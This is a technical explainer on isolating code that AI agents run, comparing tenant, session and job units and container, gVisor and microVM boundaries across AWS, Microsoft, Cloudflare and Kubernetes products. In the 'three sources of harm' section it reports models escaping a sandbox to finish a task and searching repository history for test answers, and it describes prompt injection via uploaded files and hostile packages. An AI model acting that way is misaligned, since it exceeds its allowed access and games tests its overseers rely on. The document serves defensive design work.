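# Choosing the isolation unit for code run by AI agents: session, tenant or microVM

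## What an isolation unit is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools to search, edit files and run commands, choosing each step based on earlier results. Many agents write code and run it, often on machines that belong to a company serving thousands of people at once. That company, the operator, has to decide which pieces of code may share an execution environment, meaning the memory, disk, processes and network stack in which code runs. The isolation unit is the set of runs that the operator allows to share one environment. It can be everything one customer runs, one piece of work by one user, or a single job.

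The operator also has to choose a boundary, the mechanism that separates one execution environment from another. A sandbox is an execution environment whose boundary should keep the code inside from reaching anything outside. People often merge the choice of unit with the choice of boundary. The shorthand "session, tenant or microVM", for example, lists two units followed by a boundary, since a microVM is a small virtual machine that starts fast.

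### How an agent comes to run code

Brooker (2025), in *Seven Years of Firecracker*, quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, illustrates the loop with the request "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. The first and last steps execute the repository's code, and the user types none of the commands. The agent can use anything on the command line that its user can, including package managers.

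Data analysis follows the same loop. A user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a chart, and the model writes a Python script and runs it. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes how the model can keep rewriting and rerunning a failed script until it works. The user sees the chart but may never look at the script or the failed drafts.

Packages, the bundles of code that programmers download from public registries, bring in code that neither the model nor the user wrote. Coding agents routinely add, remove and update packages, and according to *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) they update versions more often than human developers do. An agent told to set up a project installs the packages listed in the project's files. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, point out that installing a Python package can already run code from its author,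 before anyone uses the package. They also cite an earlier finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that installing an average package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers.

Developers who use AI agents end up running shell commands from a model, scripts that the agent fetches from third parties while it works, and plugins of unknown origin (Wang and Zheng, 2026, *Sandlock*). All of this is untrusted code, meaning code that nobody responsible for the system has reviewed. Most untrusted code is presumably harmless, but the operator cannot know in advance which part is not.

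### A data-analysis service with two client firms

Suppose a company sells data analysis done by AI agents. Its two clients, firm A and firm B, have 50 users each. A user uploads files and asks a question in plain language. The agent writes a script, installs the packages the script needs, runs the script and returns a table or a chart. The two firms may be competitors. Inside firm A, someone in payroll uploads salary lists that someone in marketing should not see. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, lists data analytics platforms among the uses of Lambda MicroVMs, its service for running code from users or AI in microVMs (AWS, 2026).

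The agent's code also needs an execution role and some egress. The execution role is the cloud identity whose permissions the code can use, and it lets the code fetch uploaded files from storage. Egress is network traffic leaving the environment, which the code needs because packages come from a registry on the internet. An operator can do without egress. The sandbox in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* has no internet access, so the model works with the libraries already installed. The operator of the imaginary service has decided that its analysts need more than a fixed list of libraries, so code by unknown package authors runs next to the clients' files.

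A tenant is one customer of a shared service, usually an organisation with several users. A session is one continuous piece of work with an agent, usually for one user, such as an hour spent on last quarter's sales. A job is smaller, such as one script. If a service has two tenants with 50 users each, all 100 users may be working at once, with one session each. The operator then needs two environments if it runs one per tenant, and each environment holds the files of 50 people. It needs 100 if it runs one per session. If it runs one per job, every script gets its own environment, and the number depends on how many scripts the agents write.

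### What separates one environment from another

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, disk and network. To open a file or send data, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes by where the security boundary lies. For the boundaries that matter most here, the difference is which kernel handles the system calls of the code inside the sandbox.

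A container is a set of processes with its own view of files and the network. The kernel of the host, the physical machine, produces that view and handles the container's system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the parts: namespaces give each container its own list of processes and network interfaces, control groups limit its processor time and memory, and a filter blocks system calls that the operator has ruled out. Every call that the filter allows goes straight to the kernel, which all containers on the host share.

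A user-space kernel runs on the host as an ordinary application but does a kernel's work for the code in the sandbox. The best-known one is gVisor. When a sandboxed program requests its own process number, for example, gVisor intercepts the call and returns the number from a table it keeps itself, without calling the host's kernel. If a request requires something from the host, gVisor makes its own system calls from a restricted set and never passes the program's calls through.

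A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one physical machine, with support from the processor. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which the code inside can use in full. The hypervisor and the hardware restrict what the guest kernel can reach on the host. A microVM is a small virtual machine with very few emulated devices, built to start fast. Firecracker, AWS's open-source software for creating microVMs, emulates a disk, a network connection and a serial console, but leaves out the BIOS and the older devices that a general-purpose virtual machine offers.

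Products also combine these parts. Kata Containers runs ordinary containers inside lightweight virtual machines. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) lets operators choose between gVisor and Kata for running agent-generated code on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers across many machines. A language runtime such as the Java Virtual Machine can also isolate programs from each other within a single process. Agache and colleagues rejected that option for Lambda, AWS's service for running customers' functions, because Lambda has to run arbitrary Linux programs. An agent that issues shell commands and installs packages with compiled parts has much the same requirement.

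Engineers generally rank the container as a weaker boundary than the microVM, mainly because of the shared kernel.

### Why the unit and the boundary are separate choices

"Tenant" and "session" describe who shares an environment and for how long, while "microVM" describes the boundary between that environment and the next. The early design of Lambda shows that these are separate choices. AWS used Linux containers to separate one customer's functions from each other and virtual machines to separate customers, so it had two nested units, each with its own boundary.

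An isolation boundary does not protect users on the same side of it from each other. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* calls the sandbox "the smallest unit of trust", because processes in one sandbox can read the same files, see each other and connect to the same local ports. Giving each user a separate Linux account would not help on Cloudflare's platform, because every process in a deployed sandbox runs with administrator privileges. If the data-analysis service puts all 50 users of firm A in one microVM, a guest kernel, a hypervisor and the processor's own protections separate firm A from firm B, but nothing separates firm A's marketing users from its payroll users. If the service instead gives every script its own container on one large host, users no longer share a disk, but both firms' code makes system calls to the same kernel.

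Most pairings of unit and boundary already exist as products or documented designs. AWS sells two that use microVMs, one with the tenant as the unit and the other with the session. In Lambda's tenant isolation mode, the application attaches a tenant's identifier to every request, and Lambda never uses one tenant's environment to serve another (AWS, 2025). Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for hosting agents, gives each user session its own microVM and destroys it when the session ends (AWS, *Use isolated sessions for agents*). Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes isolating sessions with a different boundary. Code that the model runs in claude.ai, the company's chat product, goes into a gVisor container with a file system that lasts only for the session.

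Smaller units also come with different boundaries. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents, uses Firecracker because it starts fast enough to give every job its own virtual machine. LiteLLM's *Swap OpenAI Code Interpreter for E2B/OpenSandbox* describes a tool that creates a sandbox when the model calls for code execution and removes it afterwards. The sandbox can come from E2B, which uses Firecracker microVMs, or OpenSandbox, which uses containers by default, so a setting can change the boundary without changing the unit.

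| Isolation unit | Container (host's kernel) | User-space kernel | MicroVM (own kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | One container for firm A, one for firm B | One gVisor sandbox for each customer | Lambda's tenant isolation mode (AWS) |
| Session | One container for each user's session | Code execution in claude.ai (Anthropic) | Bedrock AgentCore (AWS) |
| Job or single call | LiteLLM with OpenSandbox | gVisor's command for one-off runs | *Tracekit Box*; LiteLLM with E2B |

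An operator can build the setups in the cells without a product name using standard container software. An operator can also move along a row. For example, AWS now also offers AgentCore sessions on its ordinary rented servers, where InfoQ (2026) reports that a session can last up to fourteen days, compared with eight hours in a microVM. Or the operator can move down a column. AWS presents Lambda MicroVMs as suitable "for a user session, a job, or a sandbox" and lets the application control when one starts.

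The application often picks the unit through how it reuses containers. Anthropic's code execution tool starts a new container for each request unless the application sends back the identifier of an earlier container, which still holds the files from the earlier request. The unit is a single request if the application never sends the identifier, and a session if it sends the same one throughout a conversation. If the data-analysis service stored one identifier for firm A and used it for all 50 users, the unit would be the tenant, though the tool and the boundary would be the same.

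Jobs can share an environment by running in it at different times. Brooker describes a third use of Firecracker at AWS, in a database service called Aurora DSQL, where each microVM serves one database many times but handles only one transaction at a time. Lambda's tenant mode likewise reuses environments within a tenant. If two users of firm A run jobs an hour apart, the jobs may therefore run in the same environment or in different ones. Both cases fall under the tenant unit, because the unit determines who may share an environment.

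Products use "container", "session" and "tenant" in different senses, so an operator comparing platforms has to ask who can end up in the same environment, whatever the platform calls it. OpenAI defines the "container" of its Code Interpreter as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. Agache and colleagues note that "container" can mean either a way of packaging software or the usual mechanism for isolating it, and Kata keeps the packaging but changes the mechanism. In Anthropic's coding agent, a "session" is a saved conversation tied to a directory, which a user can close and reopen, and two sessions can work on the same disk. In Lambda's tenant isolation mode, a "tenant" may be an end-user. The data-analysis service could pass "firm A" as the identifier and get a tenant in the ordinary sense, or pass each employee's own identifier and get 100 much smaller tenants.

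### Three sources of harm

Anthropic divides the security risks of agents into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks from outside.

Misuse can be malicious or careless. A user may intend harm, ask the agent to get round a check that is in the way, or run a destructive command without understanding it. Podala Narasimha adds the insider with few privileges, who is allowed to use the agent and tries to get data through it that they can't access directly. In the data-analysis service, this could be an employee in firm A's marketing department who asks the agent to list every file it can find. If the whole tenant shares an environment, the list may include the salaries. In a session environment, it contains only the employee's own uploads, provided the execution role can't fetch firm A's other files from storage.

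A model can also take a harmful action that nobody requested. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. The company expects that as models improve, they will misread situations less often and make fewer mistakes overall, but get better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. The agent in the example could also do harm through a more ordinary mistake. If it runs short of disk space, it might clear out a folder it takes for temporary data and delete a colleague's half-finished analysis.

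The outsider has no account with the service and works by planting text or code in what the agent reads or installs. In prompt injection, the outsider plants text that the model then follows as an instruction. For example, a user at firm A could in good faith upload a supplier's spreadsheet that contains such text. The outsider can also plant code in a package that the agent installs. Podala Narasimha designs the defences on the assumption that after a successful injection the attacker controls everything the agent does next.

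Prasakis goes further and treats the agent as hostile whatever the cause. That rule is sound for choosing a boundary, which has to hold against the same code whoever is behind it. The cause still matters when choosing a unit, because the usual argument for letting colleagues share an environment is that they trust one another. Firm A may have good reason to trust all 50 of its employees, but if they share an environment, a single faulty script or supplier's spreadsheet can still expose everyone's work.

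## Platform documentation on environments shared by one tenant

AWS's Lambda documentation describes in detail what happens when many users share an environment. A Lambda function is a program that an AWS customer uploads once and Lambda runs for each request. The operator of the data-analysis service could upload a single function that takes a user's files and the agent's script, runs the script and returns the chart. That function would handle requests from both firm A and firm B. The operator is the AWS customer, and by default Lambda does not distinguish between the two firms.

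### Warm environments and what stays in them

Before Lambda can run a function for the first time, it has to download the code, start an environment and run the function's setup code. That takes from under 100 milliseconds to over a second, according to AWS's *Understanding the Lambda execution environment lifecycle*. To avoid repeating this work, Lambda freezes the environment after the request, keeps it for a while, and thaws it if another request for the same function arrives. Engineers call such an environment warm. Lambda ends every environment after a few hours, even one in constant use, to allow for updates and maintenance.

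A single Lambda process handles one request after another, as AWS's *Lambda isolation technologies* explains, so global variables (values that a program holds outside the code for any one request) keep their contents between requests. Cached data, open connections and files in /tmp, the environment's folder for temporary files, which can hold up to 10 GB, also remain. AWS encourages developers to take advantage of this, for example by opening a database connection once and by keeping unchanging files in /tmp. If a function crashes or times out, Lambda restarts the function's process but does not clear /tmp.

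If a function started a background process that was still working when the request ended, that process also resumes when Lambda reuses the environment. AWS tells developers to make sure background processes finish before the request ends. An operator who runs scripts written by a model can't count on that, because neither the model nor the author of a package has to follow AWS's advice. A process that one user's script started may still be running when the next user's files arrive.

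Leftover data can harm the next user as well as the previous one. AWS advises against keeping sensitive state in the environment partly because that state may change between requests. For example, if the function keeps downloaded packages in /tmp to save time, one user's script could alter a package that the next user's script loads.

AWS states in its current FAQ that each Lambda environment handles one request at a time by default. Two users of a function therefore don't share an environment at the same time, but one user's request can run in an environment that another's used earlier. The FAQ could mislead operators on this point, because AWS also writes there that Event Functions, the new name for ordinary Lambda functions, isolate "each request in its own environment".

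### Tenants of one function before the isolation mode

Lambda never reuses an environment for a different AWS customer or a different version of a function. Within one version, any request can go to any idle environment. AWS engineers Aleksandrov and Tarr (2025) write in *Secure Multi-tenant SaaS with AWS Lambda* that the environments of one function share code, settings and an execution role, but not memory or disk. Data can therefore pass from one tenant to another through memory or disk only if both use the same environment, one after the other. In the paper's example, one environment handles requests from three tenants in turn, and by the third request it holds "leftovers" from the first two.

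Developers could create a separate function for each tenant, which kept the tenants apart but meant updating and monitoring hundreds or thousands of copies of the same code. Or they could let all tenants share one function and write their own code to keep the data apart. AWS describes such custom code as prone to bugs. AWS re:Post's *re:Invent 2025*, a summary of Aleksandrov and Tarr's talk, mentions a missed cleanup step and an engineer new to the framework as possible causes of a leak.

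Cleanup code is even less reliable when the function runs untrusted scripts, because the scripts run in the same environment and may be able to tamper with the cleanup code.

### How tenant isolation mode handles a request

Tenant isolation mode, which AWS added in November 2025, moves this job from the developer's code to Lambda. AWS's *Tenant isolation* describes how it works:

1. The operator turns the mode on when creating the function and can't change the setting later.
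2. The application sends a tenant identifier with every request. If the identifier is missing, the request fails.
3. Lambda looks for an available environment that already belongs to that identifier.
4. If it finds none, it creates one and assigns it to the identifier. A tenant that sends many requests at once gets several environments.
5. Lambda may keep the environment warm afterwards, but uses it only for requests with the same identifier.

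The boundary is a microVM with or without the mode, so the mode changes only the isolation unit.

| | Without tenant isolation mode | With tenant isolation mode |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that may share an environment | All requests to one version of the function | Requests to one version with the same tenant identifier |
| Who may find data left in memory or in /tmp | Any later user of the function | Later users with the same identifier |
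| What keeps tenants' leftover data apart | The developer's own code, if anything | Lambda's choice of environment, and the microVM |
| Tenant identifier | Not needed | Required with every request |
| Execution role | The same for all tenants | The same for all tenants |

Suppose someone in firm A's payroll department sends a salary list to the data-analysis service at 9:00. An analyst at firm B sends a sales file at 9:10, and someone in firm A's marketing department sends a survey at 9:20. The function copies each upload to /tmp and leaves it there, and the agent's script can read the whole folder.

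Without the mode, Lambda can use the same environment for all three requests. Firm B's script can then read firm A's salaries, and the marketing script can read both the salaries and firm B's sales file.

Suppose the mode is on and each firm's name is its identifier. Lambda creates an environment for firm A at 9:00 and another for firm B at 9:10, even though firm A's is idle, so firm B's script finds nothing from firm A. At 9:20 Lambda can thaw firm A's environment for the marketing request. If it does, the marketing script can read the salaries left there but can't see firm B's sales file.

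Whether the salary list leaks within firm A also depends on timing. If the marketing request had arrived while the payroll script was still running, Lambda would have needed a second environment for firm A, and a new one would not have contained the list. An operator who tests the service with a few requests could easily miss a leak that occurs in normal use.

Two small demonstrations match this account. AWS wrote a function that counts its own requests in a /tmp file. The count reached 2 when the tester called the function twice as tenant A, and started again at 1 for tenant B. Tenant A's second request read the file from its first, which shows that requests from the same tenant can still share data. Jayawardana, in *Understanding Lambda Tenant Isolation*, kept the counter in a global variable and compared a function that used the mode with one that didn't. The second tenant's first request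 returned 2 without the mode and 1 with it. A handful of requests can't establish that Lambda never mixes tenants, because the counter also restarts whenever Lambda creates a new environment, so operators depend on AWS's assurance that it doesn't.

### The application supplies the identifier

The identifier can be any string of 1 to 256 permitted characters, according to AWS's *Invoke*. Jayawardana notes that Lambda sets up a separate pool of environments for every new value it receives. Operators don't register tenants in advance, so Lambda has no list of genuine tenants to check the identifier against. If the application attaches firm A's identifier to a request from firm B, Lambda may run firm B's script in an environment that still holds firm A's files.

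Developers can easily build in such a mix-up by accident. Many applications receive requests through API Gateway, an AWS service that accepts web requests and passes them to Lambda. AWS's *Invoking Lambda functions with tenant isolation* shows how to configure API Gateway to copy the tenant identifier from a header or query parameter in the user's request. The user's software sets both, so unless something else checks the value, a user at firm B can submit firm A's identifier.

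Aleksandrov and Tarr demonstrated a safer arrangement, in which a separate step checks the user's signed login token and takes the identifier from it. AWS also advises operators to validate identifiers in the application and to consider keeping a database of valid ones. The application can use such a database to reject invented identifiers, but a user at firm B could still send firm A's real one, so the application also has to check which firm the user belongs to.

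In a June 2026 post about requests that arrive through a message queue, AWS warns against automatically trusting a tenant identifier found in a message. It recommends a small routing function that rejects messages whose identifier is missing, malformed or unauthorised. But the post's code sample for queues uses a label from each message as the identifier without checking it. If an operator copied the sample unchanged, anyone able to write to the queue could choose the tenant.

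The identifier can also name a person, so the data-analysis service could send a different one for each employee. Lambda would then create a third environment at 9:20, and the marketing script would no longer find the salary list.

Jayawardana points out that identifiers are case-sensitive, so inconsistent capitalisation would turn one employee into two tenants. That wastes environments but exposes nothing. Giving two employees the same identifier, however, undoes their separation by putting their files in the same environment.

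An application could go further and generate a new identifier for each session, or even for each script, but each new environment adds a start-up delay and a fee. The operator could avoid reusing a finished session's identifier, but could not delete the environment when the user logged out, because Lambda controls when environments end. A request can also run for only 15 minutes by default, which is too short for some analyses.

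### What the recommendation for user-supplied code protects

AWS recommends the mode for applications that run code supplied by end users, because separate environments can limit the damage from code that is "incorrect or malicious". It also recommends the mode for applications that process data belonging to particular tenants.

This mode isolates requests from each other only if they have different identifiers. If the identifier names the firm, a malicious script sent by a user at firm A can't read what firm B's requests left in memory or on disk, unless it breaks out of its microVM. But it can read whatever earlier requests from firm A left in the same environment, and it can leave altered files or a running process there for the next colleague.

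The comparison table in AWS's launch post describes data on disk and in memory as "potentially accessible across invocations from the same tenant". The corresponding table in the permanent documentation, on the page that carries the recommendation, says only that data from other tenants is not accessible. The mode protects end users from one another only if the application gives each of them a separate identifier, but someone who reads that page quickly could conclude that it always does.

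AWS now directs operators who need a separate sandbox per session for untrusted or AI-generated code to Lambda MicroVMs, which it introduced in June 2026. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* suggests combining the products, so that an ordinary function handles requests and calls a MicroVM for the steps that run untrusted code. In the data-analysis service, the function could check the user's identity and firm, and a MicroVM would run the agent's script. AWS still recommends tenant isolation mode for code from end users, but its newer advice better fits an agent that spends an hour working through one user's files.

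### Kubernetes on tenants who trust each other and tenants who do not

Lambda's mode treats all tenants alike, but the Kubernetes documentation page *Multi-tenancy* distinguishes two common situations by how the tenants are related. In one, several teams from the same organisation share a cluster, which is a group of machines managed together. In the other, a software vendor runs a copy of its application for each customer.

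According to the guide, teams in one organisation often trust each other to some degree but still need access rules, resource limits and network rules. Vendors generally need strong isolation between their customers. People often call the weaker arrangement "soft" multi-tenancy and the stronger one "hard" multi-tenancy. The guide warns that these terms have no agreed definition and describes a spectrum instead. It also has no single definition of a tenant, which for a vendor can be an entire company or a single team within that company.

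The advice on untrusted code does not depend on this distinction. Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that run on the same machine. The guide says that engineers should assume untrusted code is malicious, and that they often recommend a sandbox around each pod, either a virtual machine or a user-space kernel. Google Cloud's own Kubernetes service offers gVisor as the sandbox. Google Cloud recommends it both to vendors and to organisations that run untrusted code, so a company whose only users are its own staff would also have reason to use it.

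By this reasoning, firm A's 50 employees may count as colleagues who trust each other to some degree, while the scripts their agents write count as untrusted code. The sandbox recommendation then applies even if firm A is the only customer. But the sandbox surrounds a whole pod, so it does not separate the employees' files if all 50 share the same pod.

Operators can also give each tenant its own machines. Kubernetes' *Security* recommends running pods with "different trust contexts" on separate sets of machines. Code that escapes from a container can then at first reach only the other containers on that machine. The multi-tenancy guide adds that a skilled attacker could use the permissions of Kubernetes' own software on the machine to reach other machines.

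Labels and settings on each pod keep tenants on their own machines. Google Cloud points out that a malicious user who controls those settings can copy another tenant's label. Firm B's user could do much the same on Lambda through the unchecked header. In both cases, separating tenants by label is reliable only if untrusted users can't write the labels.

Google Cloud also notes that data can be left behind on graphics processors and Google's AI chips, which don't automatically clear their memory between pods as Linux does before giving memory to a new process. Unless the operator restarts the virtual machine between pods, Google considers reusing a chip suitable only for "trusted multi-tenancy", where everything that runs on the chip is equally sensitive. Firm A's payroll and marketing data would not meet that condition, even though both belong to the same tenant.

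The Kubernetes guide says it can be hard to decide where a tenant begins and ends. Operators often assign each tenant a namespace, which is a named section of a cluster that can have its own access rules. However, an organisation may have divisions, teams and subteams, and the guide leaves open which of them should get a namespace. It describes giving each application its own namespace as common practice, even when one tenant runs several applications. According to the guide, a rule that gives a user more access than the user needs is a sign that the operator should divide the namespace further.

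## Platform documentation on environments for one session

An operator who gives every session its own environment does not have to decide what counts as one tenant. Firm A's payroll and marketing staff work in separate environments whether the operator counts them as one tenant or two. AgentCore Runtime, the part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore that runs agents, starts a microVM for each session, and AWS documents the microVM's lifecycle from the first request to the last.

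### Why AWS moved from functions to sessions

AWS already had Lambda when it built AgentCore. Brooker, an AWS engineer, writes that Lambda's per-function model "isn't rich enough for agents", because agents do many different kinds of work for different customers. A conventional function runs the same program for every request, so the main danger in reusing its environment is leftover data. An agent may run a new, unreviewed script for each request.

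According to Brooker, agent sessions last from milliseconds to hours and hold anything from no context to gigabytes of it. An analyst who asks the data-analysis service for a second chart expects the agent to still have the data it cleaned for the first, so the environment has to persist between requests.

Brooker's security argument is that if AWS destroys the microVM at the end of the session, two sessions can affect each other only through channels that a developer set up on purpose, such as a memory service or a tool that stores data. An operator using AgentCore can therefore start from a list of the channels that the application uses, whereas one who reuses Lambda environments has to consider everything a script might leave behind.

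Microsoft makes much the same case for hosted agents, its competing service, in *Introducing the new hosted agents in Foundry Agent Service* (2026). It argues that many users can share one instance of a web application, but that agents write files, run code and hold credentials, which makes sharing a container across sessions "unsafe". Both companies are arguing for their own products, and neither gives figures on how often shared environments leak. The argument is still plausible, because AWS's Lambda documentation describes how files and processes stay behind.

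### From the first request to termination

AWS and AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* together describe the following sequence:

1. The application sends a request with a session ID of at least 33 characters. If it leaves the ID out of the first request, AgentCore creates one.
2. AgentCore starts a new microVM for that ID and runs the agent in it.
3. AgentCore sends later requests with the same ID to the same microVM, where the agent finds its earlier files and processes.
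4. Once the agent has no request or background task in progress, the session counts as idle. After 15 idle minutes, AgentCore terminates the microVM.
5. AgentCore also terminates a microVM that has existed for eight hours, one that fails its health checks, or one that the application asks it to stop.
6. AgentCore clears the memory. The session ID stays valid, and the next request that uses it starts a new microVM.

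The 15-minute idle limit and the eight-hour lifetime limit are defaults. Operators can shorten either to as little as one minute and raise the idle limit up to eight hours. Each new request resets the idle timer, but nothing resets the lifetime timer.

Suppose the payroll employee from the Lambda example uploads the salary list at 9:00, this time to a version of the service that runs on AgentCore. The agent copies the list to disk, installs a package and draws a chart. At 9:10 the employee asks for a second chart, and the agent finds the list and the package where it left them. The last answer arrives at 9:20. The marketing employee uploads a survey, also at 9:20, and the application sends a different session ID, so AgentCore starts another microVM even though the payroll one is now idle. At 9:35 AgentCore terminates the payroll microVM. If the payroll employee returns at 14:00 with the same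 ID, the agent starts with an empty disk. If the employee had kept asking questions all day, AgentCore would still have terminated the microVM at 17:00.

Unlike on Lambda, timing doesn't affect whether the marketing script can read the salary list from disk. An operator who tests the service with two session IDs sees the same separation that users get under heavy load.

What earlier code leaves behind can persist within a session, much as it does on Lambda, so a hostile package installed at 9:00 can still affect anything the employee uploads at 9:10. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, each microVM also contains a small server that manages the session's lifecycle and storage, and code running in the microVM could disrupt the session or open a command shell in it by reaching this server. AWS states that the damage can't extend to other sessions.

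AgentCore tracks ordinary requests and commands automatically, but the agent's own code has to report that a background task is running. If an agent starts an hour-long calculation in the background without reporting it, AgentCore treats the session as idle and can terminate it after 15 minutes.

AWS treats a session as valid until the operator deletes the agent's runtime, so one session can use many microVMs in succession. Brooker's statement that AWS destroys the microVM when the session is over applies to each of those microVMs. Whether the user's files are deleted too depends on how the operator sets up storage.

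### Storage that survives the microVM

By default, AgentCore saves nothing from a microVM's disk. In March 2026, AWS introduced managed session storage, an optional folder whose contents AgentCore keeps after the microVM ends. The feature is still in preview, and *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) gives a limit of 1 GB per session. AgentCore copies the folder to separate storage while the agent works, and restores it in a new microVM when a request restarts the session. It writes the last changes during shutdown, so applications that stop a session themselves should wait for the stop to finish before restarting it.

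With this folder, the payroll employee who returns at 14:00 finds the salary list again. Everything else in the folder also persists, including any file that a hostile package altered. A later section covers how such persistent state affects an agent's behaviour. AgentCore deletes the folder's contents after 14 days without a request. According to AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime*, it also deletes them when the operator updates the agent to a new version, so a routine update can wipe work that users expected to keep.

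AWS promises that each session can reach only its own managed storage. It makes no such promise about file systems that operators own and attach themselves, an option it added in May 2026. AgentCore makes an attached file system available in every session of the agent. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports bring-your-own file system* (2026) presents this sharing as an advantage, because one session can use data that another produced. New sessions also no longer need to download prepared datasets and tools.

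If the operator of the data-analysis service attached one file system to all sessions and let agents save uploads there, a script in any session could read both firms' files. Every session would still have its own microVM, but the isolation unit for those files would be the whole service. AWS advises developers to include the session in each file's name or to use file locks. These measures keep well-behaved agents from accidentally overwriting each other's work, but they don't stop a hostile script from reading another user's file. For reference data that agents only need to read, the operator can leave write permission out of the execution role so that one session can't alter files that later sessions read.

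Whether sessions share files can depend on how one folder path is written. Since November 2026, operators can attach a storage bucket, a named store of files in Amazon's S3 service, and specify which folder the agent uses. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, each session gets its own folder if the path contains a placeholder for the session ID, while all sessions share one folder if the path is fixed.

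Sessions with separate microVMs and folders still share an execution role, which may be able to fetch other users' uploads from storage. In October 2026 AWS added session context keys, which let the operator write a single policy that limits each session to its own data. Before that, operators needed a separate role for each session to do this. The keys work only for agents on the second version of AgentCore's platform, so an operator with older agents has to check what the shared role permits.

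### A session ID routes a request but does not identify the caller

AgentCore uses the session ID to find the right microVM. According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, it first checks that the caller is allowed to use the agent and that the ID has a valid format. It doesn't check that the session belongs to the caller.

In most applications, users never contact AgentCore directly. The 100 users in this example sign in to the data-analysis service, whose backend calls AgentCore under one cloud identity for all of them. Every request comes from the same authorised caller, so only the session ID distinguishes one user's requests from another's. AWS therefore makes the customer responsible for recording which sessions belong to which user, which is usually called binding.

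Suppose the service's web page sends the session ID with each question, and the backend passes it on unchecked. A marketing employee who obtains the payroll session's ID could send a question with it. AgentCore would route the question to the payroll microVM, and the agent there would answer it using the salary list. A user at firm B could do the same, since AgentCore doesn't distinguish between the two firms. A stronger boundary wouldn't prevent this, because no code has to escape.

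The exposure continues after AgentCore terminates the microVM because the session ID remains valid. A request made days later would start a new microVM and, if the operator had turned on session storage, restore the saved files for whoever sent the request.

An outsider first has to learn or guess the session ID. AWS's sample code builds one from a user number and a conversation number, and offers a random identifier only as an alternative, in a comment. The sample ID is long enough to pass AgentCore's format check but much easier to guess than a random one. Random IDs are impractical to guess, but they can still end up in a log or a shared link, so they don't replace binding.

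AWS recommends that the backend look up the session ID from the user's verified login and never accept it directly from the user's software. In the example, the backend would keep a table of users and their sessions. The marketing employee's request could then reach only that employee's own sessions, whatever ID the web page sent. AWS also leaves it to the backend to limit how many sessions each user can open.

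For applications with high security needs, AWS recommends giving each user or tenant a separate cloud identity for calling the agent, and describes this as the strongest control. But AWS also says that AgentCore checks whether an identity may use the agent's runtime, but not whether it may use a particular session. Two identities with access to the same runtime could presumably use each other's session IDs. If so, separate identities would help only if each also had a separate runtime, and otherwise the backend's table would still be necessary.

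Separate identities make session mix-ups easier to spot. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, records the calling identity with the session ID, so an operator can search for an identity that used a session created by another. If one backend identity makes every call, the log shows the same caller each time, so the operator has to rely on the application's own records.

In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, every session has an isolation key, and a caller can reach only sessions with the same key. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* describes two ways to set the key. By default, Foundry derives it from the caller's login token, so people who sign in individually can't reach each other's sessions. But if the data-analysis service's backend signs in on everyone's behalf, all 100 users would share one key. The backend can instead send a key for each user in a header. Foundry accepts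 these keys without validating them, and Microsoft states that the key is not an authentication mechanism.

On Cloudflare's platform, an application reaches a sandbox by name, and anyone whose request carries that name can get the files inside. Cloudflare tells developers to derive the name from the authenticated user. Its how-to guides take the name from the web address instead, which Cloudflare says is only to keep the examples short. As with AWS's sample code for message queues, developers who copy these examples into a real service also copy their security weakness.

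A platform can bind sessions to users itself when it knows who the user is. AgentCore Gateway, a separate AWS product that passes requests from agents to their tools, has offered sessions since May 2026 and ties each one to the authenticated user. In June, *MCP Identity Gateway session IDs are now bound to the authenticated user* (2026) announced a similar change to a gateway made by Aembit, an identity-software company. Aembit presented the change as a fix for a flaw through which one user's session "could carry over to another identity". The announcement doesn't mention any exploitation of the flaw, but it shows that a company specialising in identity had shipped a product without this check.

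### How eight platforms compare

The table covers three AWS products and five from other developers.

| Platform | Isolation unit | Boundary | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore microVMs | Session | MicroVM | Nothing by default; optional storage for one session or shared by many |
| AgentCore Instances | Session, with one or more agents | A rented server for each session | Attached disks, until someone deletes the session |
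| Lambda MicroVMs | Session, job or another unit that the application chooses | MicroVM | Memory and disk while suspended |
| Foundry hosted agents | Session | Virtual machine | Home folder and uploaded files, for up to 30 days |
| claude.ai code execution | Session | gVisor container | Nothing after the session |
| Claude Cowork | One user's workspace | Virtual machine on the user's computer | The workspace folder |
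| Cloudflare Sandbox | All requests that use the same sandbox name | Cloudflare's Containers product | Files while the sandbox runs, and longer in a snapshot |
| Kubernetes Agent Sandbox | Whatever the operator assigns to one sandbox | gVisor or Kata Containers | The sandbox's state, until the operator deletes it |

AgentCore and Foundry are similar in the first three columns but have opposite defaults in the fourth. Both release the computing power after 15 idle minutes. AgentCore then discards the files unless the operator has asked for storage, while Foundry keeps them until the next request or for up to 30 days. An operator who moved the data-analysis service from AgentCore to Foundry without changing any settings would start keeping salary lists for weeks. Foundry users may like being able to resume a half-finished analysis, but the operator has to remember to delete sessions that hold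 sensitive files.

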